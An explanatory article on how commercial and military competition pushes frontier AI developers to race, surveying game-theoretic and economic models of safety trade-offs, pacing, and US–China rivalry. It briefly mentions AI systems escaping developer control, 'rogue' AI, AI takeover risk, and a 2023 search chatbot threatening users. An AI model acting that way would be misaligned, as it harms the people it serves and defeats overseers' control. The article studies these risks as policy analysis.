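# Economic and military incentives driving AI development, and what it would take to change them

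## The claim that competition makes AI development dangerous

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and several rivals in China. The work takes a great deal of compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Investors pay for it in the hope of very large profits, and governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of economic and military strength.

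Many researchers, officials and company heads argue that this rivalry pushes developers to move faster than is safe, even when each would prefer a slower pace. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, all of whom have some say over how fast their own companies go. They turned to a government because, according to the statement, fierce competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

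People who make this claim worry about three large dangers. Developers could lose control of AI systems that pursue goals nobody meant to give them. A group or government could use very capable AI to engineer a pandemic, for example, or to seize power over the whole world, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn of the latter in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). The United States and China could stumble into war if either feared that the other was about to gain a decisive lead.

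### Why careful people might hurry

In this debate, racing means developing AI faster or with fewer precautions than a developer would choose if its rivals also held back. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, gives the fullest early account of why this might happen. Its argument has four steps.

The claim begins with a first-mover prize, the extra profit or power that a developer expects from reaching a capability before its rivals. The first company to market can keep its methods secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before others do.

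Speed also competes with safety for the same people and compute. Engineers who test a system for dangerous behaviour could be building the next one, and a company that delays a release until the evidence looks good gives its rivals more time to advance. Some safety work improves the product and may even speed up development, but the argument only requires that the last dollar spent on safety adds less speed than it would if spent elsewhere.

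The third step is that AI can harm people other than those who build or buy it. An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who takes it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall over faulty brakes, which endangered pedestrians as well as the cars' buyers. AI can harm a wider range of outsiders. A court may buy software that scores defendants, but the defendants bear its mistakes, and people not yet born may be harmed but can't sue. A company's losses are also capped. If an accident did a thousand times more damage than the company could pay for, its owners would still lose only what they had put in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to spend on safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

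Competition makes each developer go faster than they would all choose together. When one company cuts back on testing to save time, it improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut back too. They end up in roughly the same order as before, but with riskier systems. Askell and colleagues think this could continue until even the winner gains almost nothing.

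Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't cut safety in the same way. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers make drug companies pay for their failures, which keeps safety above some minimum. The claim about AI is therefore that the danger comes from competition combined with harm that the competitors mostly don't pay for. Competition alone can be good for the public. In a price war, for example, every firm would do better if all held back, but customers benefit because they don't.

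### Two developers and a table of payoffs

The table shows the payoffs when developers A and B each choose to be careful or to go fast. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A goes fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful too, but 4 by going fast and taking the prize. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going fast too, but 0 by being careful, because B takes the prize and A still lives with the danger B creates. A does better by going fast in both cases, and so does B, so both end up with 1 when both could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the harshest kind of collective-action problem, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off than joint restraint would. A developer that gets 4 is free riding,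 because it benefits from the safety the other's restraint provides without restraining itself.

Trusting B does not give A a reason to be careful. If A thinks B will be careful with probability p, being careful is worth 3p to A on average, and going fast is worth 4p + (1 − p), which is 3p + 1. Going fast is therefore worth 1 more to A, whatever p is.

With the other payoffs unchanged, a developer that goes fast against a careful rival might get 2 instead of 4, perhaps because others copy its lead within months.

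| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A goes fast | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to be careful if B is careful, but still prefers to go fast if B does. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, with two stable outcomes, one good and one bad. Being careful is still worth 3p, but going fast is now worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so A will be careful if it thinks B is more likely than not to be careful too. An inspection that let each side see the other's conduct might be enough to reach the good outcome. In the first table, inspection would not be enough unless something also changed the payoffs, such as a fine or a common rule (a limit that binds every competitor at once, with a penalty for breaking it).

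Real companies compete repeatedly, which weakens the conclusion from the first table. A developer that expects to face the same rival next year has a reason to behave well now. But this works only if each can tell what the other did and they will still be competing next year. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid AI progress would make the contest more like a single round.

Dasdan (2026) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that the first table plausibly describes AI, because speed brings a decisive lead if rivals restrain themselves, and restraint brings obsolescence if they don't. He says he has not established this in general. He also acknowledges that a developer confident of winning might prefer the race to joint restraint, in which case the two sides would no longer share an interest in slowing down. He replies that a catastrophe would not spare the winner, that nobody knows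 in advance who will win, and that leads may not last, because rivals copy, steal or rediscover what the leader has. The last point also weakens the case for the first table, because if leads disappear quickly, the 4 in that table is too high and the situation moves towards the second table, where restraint is much easier to arrange.

### From a decisive advantage to two races

The argument in its present form is about a decade old. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Anyone who believes such a lead is possible has a strong reason to hurry. In 2016 Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of teams that skimp on safety to win. Two years later OpenAI wrote in its Charter, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI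 Safety Risks* (2025) quotes, that it was concerned about late-stage development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Askell and colleagues then set out the economics systematically.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives the account that reached the widest audience. It lists four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, organisational accidents, "rogue" AI that escapes control, and the AI race. The race is the structural source, meaning that circumstances can lead people to deploy unsafe systems even though nobody wants the result. The paper divides it into a corporate race and a military one.

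Hendrycks and colleagues describe a corporate race for revenue, investment and market share. When Microsoft launched its AI search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "A race starts today", and within weeks the chatbot had threatened users. Another Microsoft executive wrote in an internal email that it would be a fatal error just then "to worry about things that can be fixed later". Hendrycks and colleagues compare these events with older disasters. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, planned the Pinto in 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing rushed out an updated airliner to compete with Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people. In 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked gas that killed thousands, after its owner had cut maintenance and training as profits fell.

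These cases show that competitive pressure can end badly, but not how often it does, because Hendrycks and colleagues picked them for their bad outcomes. Bhopal also seems to have had more to do with cutting costs than with speed.

Fear of a rival state's advantage drives the military race, which doesn't depend on profit. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how AI could speed up fighting until human commanders can't keep up, so that each side hands more decisions to machines because it expects the other to. A false alarm could then set off what they call a "flash war," by analogy with the 2010 "flash crash," when trading algorithms reacting to one another wiped out a trillion dollars of share value in minutes.

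They also give an illustrative example in which military leaders believe that automating their weapons carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of them, with human extinction as a possible result, and that not automating means a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. If automation removed the danger of defeat altogether, a leader would refuse it only if they considered extinction more than 9.9 times as bad as defeat (0.99 divided by 0.10). Most people would, but someone who regards defeat as the end of the nation might not. If the other side reasons the same way and also automates, neither gains an advantage, and the two 10 per cent risks, if independent, add up to a 19 per cent chance that at least one side loses control.

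A government can bind all the companies on its territory, but no higher authority can bind governments. This difference between the corporate race and the international one affects anything that could be done about either. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make this point about safety rules in general in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, arguing that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom but is hard to apply beyond a sovereign state's borders.

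### How each incentive feeds the other

Economic and military incentives are hard to separate in practice. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of companies competing for market share and investors' money. It notes that Anthropic, whose chief executive calls for a slower pace, was preparing to sell shares to the public while talking of a $30 trillion market.

Security fears help such companies by bringing in customers. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites US defence awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. The fears also weaken the case for rules. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes, senators from both parties spoke of beating China, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

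Commercial incentives also strengthen military ones, because companies chasing revenue produce systems that armed forces can use, which gives rival governments something to fear. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, adds that China's leaders can hear what American companies tell Washington. If those leaders believe that whoever leads in AI will dominate the world, they have a strong reason to speed up, and American companies can then cite that as proof of what they told Washington.

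Dasdan concludes that military motives would still drive AI development even if companies agreed to slow down for safety, and that market pressure would be just as strong even if governments reached an arms agreement.

### What could be wrong with the claim

AI development may be less of a race than people say. Askell and colleagues admit that first-mover advantages do not always exist, and that later entrants often do better by learning from the pioneer's mistakes. They call their paper an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. There is even more doubt about a race between states, because people dispute whether China is racing at all. One view, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), is that the US–China race began as a fiction, and that the real race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do) is between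 companies, most of them American.

Competition may also reward safety. Customers avoid products they think dangerous, and a bad accident invites lawsuits and regulation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes the comment that developers will want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania. In another comment, a respondent predicts that market pressure will push firms to release models even when they know that serious harm is probable. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic set out to get companies to compete on safety, in a "race to the top", though he now thinks more is needed. Much depends on whether buyers can judge how safe a model is. Like airline passengers, who can't inspect the flight software, they mostly can't check for themselves, so the market may end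 up rewarding the appearance of safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats competition as a real source of risk but warns against assuming that it always reduces safety.

Another objection is that delay is itself harmful. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. People now alive will die of diseases that advanced AI might cure, and under many of his assumptions even a high chance of catastrophe is worth accepting for their sake. That result counts only the interests of people who already exist, and Bostrom stressed when he posted the paper online that a full judgment would have to weigh other important factors. The objection still bears directly on the payoff table, because if delay does enough harm, joint restraint is worth less than 3 to each side. If it is worth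 less than 1, both developers are right to go fast and there is no collective-action problem to solve.

A separate drawback of holding back is that rivals gain ground. In a 2026 essay on where the United States and China might stand in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so that authoritarian governments do not set the rules for it. The two-player table omits this drawback because it has no third developer who keeps going while A and B hold back.

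## Economic models of companies racing

The payoff tables above reduce the race to two choices and some invented payoffs. Economists have built more detailed models, in which companies choose how fast or how carefully to work and the chance of catastrophe depends on their choices. Economists can use these models to change one assumption at a time and see whether companies still race, but not to determine how large the real risk is.

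### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an early model that later papers still cite, usually in its 2016 journal version. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

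A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 after a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so its expected gain is εse/μ. Lowering safety also makes disaster slightly more likely, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. The expected loss is therefore ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing its safety level alone. If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

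When two teams race and both the importance of skill (μ) and the enmity between teams (e) are 1, each team chooses a safety level (s) of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, 80 per cent do, because each team is less likely to win and so its own carelessness is less likely to matter. If the enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, they take full precautions and the risk disappears. The risk also falls as μ rises, because cutting corners then does little to help a team beat more skilled rivals.

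Less obviously, giving teams more information can raise the risk. If the two teams in the first example each learn their own capability, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak will skimp on safety to try to win. The risk is also 67 per cent if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader with a rival close behind has to be less cautious to stay ahead. At the lower enmity of 0.5, the risk is zero when neither team knows either capability, 56 per cent when each knows only its own, and 42 per cent when both know both. In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, but once they know their own, knowing their rivals' too can reduce it.

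Adding teams can occasionally lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. When e is 0.5 and μ is 4, which makes capability matter a great deal, the risk falls slightly, from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications in their model. They assume that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, and that none would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. They also assume that each team chooses its safety level without being able to observe the others and respond, which matters a good deal for their findings about information.

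### Whether more rivals add to the danger

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that more competitors make the race more dangerous, but for a different reason. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows them down. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

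When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI carries a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100, and otherwise brings its builder 10. The winner's expected payoff is 8 − 20, or −12, so every firm would be better off if none of them built it. But a firm that drops out while the others continue still faces the expected loss of 20, and gives up any chance of the 8. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about catastrophe and ask for rules that would bind everyone, yet still spend billions on building AI.

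Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development. It also raises the risk when the number of firms is above the critical number, but with fewer firms it can lower the risk, because they spend some of the resources on safety. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only a few companies.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers can help by reducing the number of competitors. A firm that convincingly commits to more safety work can lead its rivals to slow down too, and so can a cautious project with government backing. They say these policies improve welfare only in some environments.

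*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models developers who each decide how tightly to restrict their AI. Looser restrictions make an AI stronger against its competitors, but beyond some unknown level they lead to a catastrophe for everyone. Whether that happens depends only on the least restricted AI, much as some physicists feared in 1942 that a single atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

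A developer with stricter safety standards than its least strict rival can lower them to that rival's level without adding any danger, so it does. All developers end up with the same standards, and the one that cares most about winning sets them, whatever the most cautious developer prefers.

The risk of catastrophe is highest when only two developers compete. Suppose the developer keenest to win values victory at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe, and the risk rises at a constant rate as restrictions loosen. If a developer whose AI is 10 per cent stronger than a single rival's wins 57 per cent of the time, then under Polborn's formula the chance of catastrophe is 6.7 per cent with two developers, 4.5 per cent with five and 2.6 per cent with ten. If the same advantage wins 95 per cent of the time, the chances are 42, 32 and 21 per cent. These figures are for the safest stable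 outcomes. An outcome where every developer is completely reckless is also stable, because none can reduce the danger by being careful alone.

The models disagree because they differ in how a company's own carelessness harms it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team's carelessness matters only if that team wins, so the expected harm to it shrinks as more teams join, while the gain stays the same. In Polborn's 2025 model, a developer at the front faces the whole danger it creates however many rivals it has ("dead is dead", as he puts it), but one small step is less likely to beat many rivals than a few. Also, the only downside of restrictions in that model is weaker AI, so there is no fixed pool of resources for new entrants to divide. Merging five companies into two would make things safer in the 2026 model and more dangerous in the 2025 one, though in both, a single developer is better than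 two.

Competition can also lead companies to delay a release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI now or test it and release it later. An early release wins market share, but it also shows whether the system is safe. Because the firms use similar methods, each can learn about its own system from the other's release. Both may release too early, or each may wait for the other to take the risk, so that they release later than would be best for their joint profits.

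Firms release prematurely when the chance that the systems are unsafe is fairly low, and wait too long when it is higher. If it is higher still, no firm releases early, which would also maximise joint profits. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system and so prevent further harm. That is reasonable for many faulty products, but wouldn't hold for an AI that had escaped its developer's control.

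### How two companies can hold each other back

Real companies can see a rival speed up or slow down, and react. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this by letting two firms choose, at any moment, a speed from 0 (paused) to 1 (as fast as possible). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1.

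There is no danger while the more capable of the two AIs is at or below the threshold. Once it rises above the threshold, both firms face a hazard, meaning a chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits. In this model, pacing means moving at speed g to stay level with the threshold.

A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β, which is smaller than α. If both race, their profits therefore grow at rate α − β, and if both pace, at g(α − β). The firms discount future profits at rate r. A constant hazard, λ, works like extra discounting, because at every moment there is a chance that the profits will stop. For two firms that start level with the threshold, each earning 1 per unit of time, this gives:

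- Value of pacing together: 1 / (r − g(α − β))
- Value of racing together: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). Here λ is the hazard the firms avoid when both slow down, and (1 − g)(α − β) is the growth in profits that each firm gives up.

A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps gaining on it. If the hazard exceeds even that amount, a firm that is ahead will slow down for a while though its rival never does, so the two firms can't both race forever.

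With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The table shows one hazard from each region.

| Hazard above the threshold | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.45 | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.37 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing only |

The middle row is an assurance game like the one in the second payoff table above. Both firms prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to.

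So greater danger makes restraint easier, at least if both firms know about it. Faster progress on safety and more patient firms also help. But even at a hazard of 0.2, two firms that race forever will eventually have a catastrophe. They keep racing at that hazard only because they consider nothing but their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also considered the harm to everyone else.

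Pacing also requires that AI not already be far above the safety threshold. Otherwise, the leading firm prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth and continued danger.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. If a firm can develop a model internally for a time L before its rival sees it, it can race unnoticed and build a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if the rival starts racing once it finds out. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.7, pacing survives only if L is less than about 0.2, which corresponds to a secret lead of 0.1. Pacing fails at a hazard of 0.2 however short the delay, and can survive at a hazard of 1.2 however long the delay. At hazards in between, an outside evaluator with access to unreleased models might therefore be enough to make pacing possible by shortening the delay.

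This differs from the earlier finding that teams are more dangerous when they know each other's capabilities because those teams chose only once, so they could use the information only to judge how much risk they needed to take. Here the firms can respond to what they see, which removes much of the reward for speeding up in secret.

In the companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), a firm that stops can't start again, and the danger ends only when both have stopped. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the gain from another step, the race ends at a limited level of technology, because the first firm to stop knows that the other will follow.

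If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, racing forever can be stable, and catastrophe is then certain. A firm that stops first loses ground to its rival, and remains in danger, until the rival notices. With faster detection, racing forever is no longer stable, but each firm still prefers to stop second, so both stop too late, by an amount roughly proportional to the average delay in detection. If each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop, every outcome ends in catastrophe.

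### A race with numbers attached

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the causes of a race between three companies. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which Gan calls the takeoff period. Each company chooses how much of its compute to devote to making AI more capable, devotes 5 per cent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

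Using a capable model and training a stronger one both create danger, and safety research reduces the danger from each. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at any later level of capability by about 64 per cent. A slower company therefore knows more about safety when it reaches the dangerous levels, but it also spends longer at each level.

Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must lower the total hazard before a company will accept it. If a common rule delays all three companies together, the required reduction is only 0.25 per cent, which is the monthly cost of waiting for future profits. A company acting alone requires a reduction of 8.3 per cent. The formula for a company acting alone is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly cost of waiting, κ measures how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning the commercial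 prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value.

The first term is 3 × 0.25, or 0.75 per cent. One company's delay removes only a third of the hazard that the same delay by all three would, so the company needs three times as much in return. The second term is 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 per cent, because a company that waits also becomes less likely to win the prize. With Gan's value for κ, a company a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with one third if all three are level.

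When the companies race, they spend half their compute on capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under the common rule that would maximise their joint payoff, they spend only 0.06 per cent of their compute on capability research, and AI keeps improving mainly because their total compute doubles every six months. The period then lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 5.8 per cent. If the rule could delay the end of the period by no more than a year, the best possible result would be a 30-month period and a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

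The shares of the danger that come from the prize and from the shared hazard depend on which is removed first. If speed no longer affects who wins, but each company still counts only its own part of the hazard, the risk falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each company first has to count in full the hazard from its own research, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the prize then closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the gap.

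The order matters because the effects of the two causes multiply. A company that takes only a third of the hazard into account responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed, including the prize.

Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The table's figure of 48 months comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the research share in that case.

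| | 75 per cent case | 25 per cent case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Takeoff period under the common rule | 69 months | about 48 months |
| Compute spent on capability research under the rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Hazard cut a racing company needs for a month's delay | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Prize's part of the gap, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Prize's part of the gap, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
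| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

At the lower risk, the shared hazard accounts for slightly more of the gap than the prize does. Racing is still much more dangerous than the common rule, but by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

The number of companies also matters a great deal. In the 75 per cent case, two companies would spend 11 per cent of their compute on capability research and face a 53 per cent risk, while four would spend 95 per cent, the most they could, and face an 81 per cent risk. Gan assumes here that the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each new company adds its own hazard instead, companies may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculates.

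### What would slow the companies down

One company's restraint achieves fairly little in Gan's model. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their capability research from 50 to 35 per cent of compute, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Milder restraint achieves about as much in proportion. This is consistent with the finding that a credible commitment leads rivals to slow down, but Gan shows that rivals may instead respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up if the prize is small compared with what every surviving company keeps anyway.

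Open publication works much better, at least in theory. If every company published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would not compete for the prize. A company that did more research would also advance all the others, and would have to weigh the whole hazard against its own gain. The companies would then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them to, and the risk would be 5.8 per cent in the first case and 3.8 per cent in the second.

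Real companies are unlikely to come close to this. Even a short delay before publication restores some of the head start, and private research restores more. Foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out, could also use whatever the companies publish.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, covers safety controls and audits but not speed. In the model it doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster. Audits could still make the race safer by getting companies to do more safety work. If all three companies in the model raised safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of their compute, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. But they would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, because extra speed would now be less dangerous. With the same safety effort under a common rule, the risk would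 be 4.1 per cent.

If audits instead made each hour of safety research more productive, the companies would race faster, which would cancel between 26 and 34 per cent of the benefit. Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work.

All these percentages depend on the figures Gan started with. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 25 per cent is a lower case based on another group's forecast of AI takeover. Gan also assumed that racing companies use half their compute for capability research, then calculated how strongly the prize must reward speed for them to do so. The result therefore can't be evidence that companies race this hard.

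Gan describes the numbers as illustrative. He also notes that companies in the model can't change their research share or earn money from customers during the race, and can't choose their own safety effort. The common rule maximises the companies' own expected gains, so it leaves out the benefits to customers and the harm to everyone else.

Even with no prize for speed, the companies would spend more than half their compute on capability research if the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12 per cent. They would do so because they dislike waiting and count only part of the hazard. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives figures of 5 to 10 per cent, though not specifically for a full-speed race. If the chance in such a race is that low, removing the prize would not by itself slow the companies below the pace Gan assumes.

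## Models of states racing

When countries race, no higher authority can enforce agreements between them, so a deal lasts only while each country finds it worth keeping. They compete for security as well as money, and a government may fear a rival's victory more than an accident of its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, quote Albert Einstein's remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

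### When speeding up pays whatever the rival does

The simplest model comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes two countries that each choose either a baseline pace of development or a faster one with less attention to risk. The first to develop AGI, defined here as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks that matter to the economy or the military, gets a payoff of A. The other adopts the technology later and gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of losing control of AGI, of misuse and of war.

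A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), the extra chance of being first multiplied by the value of being first. If that gain exceeds c, accelerating is better whatever the other country does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is less than c, it is an assurance game, in which joint restraint and joint racing can both last.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so that a country accelerating alone gains 0.25 × (10 − 2), or 2. The table shows one country's average payoff at a cost below 2 and at one above 2.

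| | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

At the higher cost, a country with a careful rival prefers to be careful too. But if its rival accelerates, it still does better by accelerating, whatever the value of c, because it bears c either way. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one.

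*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is so dangerous that it must be an assurance game. In the RAND model, this amounts to claiming that c is larger than the gain from accelerating alone.

Repeated play can make restraint possible even when c is small. In the longer version of the RAND model, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and meanwhile earn smaller returns from ordinary AI. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does so once. Suppose c is 1, AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any round, and the smaller returns are ignored. A country that breaks the truce then has a 10 per cent chance of catching its rival unprepared, which is worth 7, and a 90 per cent chance of ending up in an all-out race, which is worth 5. Breaking the truce is therefore worth 5.2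 on average, less than the 6 from keeping it.

With these numbers, cheating is again the better strategy once AGI is more likely than not to arrive within a round. A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice what its rival has done and respond. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets close. Faster inspection helps sustain it by shortening the round, and so do good returns from careful development, especially when AGI still seems far off.

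### When a bigger catastrophe deters nobody

In the RAND model, a large enough danger gives countries a reason to cooperate. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that it may make no difference at all. He models a country that must choose between deploying AGI and letting its rival deploy first. Let V be the value of AGI to the winner, I the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe, and D the loss to each country if it isn't. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

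- Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

The term containing D is the same whether the country deploys or lets its rival go first, so it cancels out. With V at 100, I at 10, π at 0.5 and D at 1,000, deploying is worth −460 and letting the rival go first is worth −500. The country deploys even though it expects a large loss, and it would do the same if D were a million. Tan argues that nuclear weapons are different because a country that doesn't launch them can expect to survive, so the more destructive a nuclear war would be, the stronger its reason not to start one.

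A country that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its AGI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent, going first is worth an extra 0.1 × D, or 100 in this example. In this case, a worse potential catastrophe speeds up the race. Tan notes that the heads of several AI companies have used this reasoning to defend their haste.

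But D cancels only because the rival is sure to deploy if the first country doesn't. If the rival would wait as well, waiting is worth 0 instead of −500, and a large D is a strong reason to wait. Tan says his model describes a race already under way, while the RAND model describes a choice made before it starts. That may be true of the two models, but a real race can still stop if each side comes to believe that the other would stop too.

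### Why a trailing country may take the biggest risks

The countries in both of these models are equally capable. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper, models a race in which one is ahead. Countries learn about a technology over time, and in each period they can wait or deploy it. A country may deploy the most powerful version it can build, or a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both countries. Only a country that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can deploy the technology without risk. Both countries would rather lose than suffer a disaster, but this preference weakens as the enmity between them grows.

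A trailing country that wants to deploy AI has only a version it barely understands. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, it would run an 11 per cent risk of disaster each time it tried. If it caught up, it could get the same performance at a risk of 1 per cent. When enmity is high and its inferior technology still has a fair chance of winning, the trailing country deploys despite the risk. The leader may then take more risks too, to finish before the trailing country causes a disaster, so the world becomes safer if the trailing country catches up. When enmity is lower, or the trailing country's technology is too weak to win, it waits, and a close race is more dangerous than one with a wide gap.

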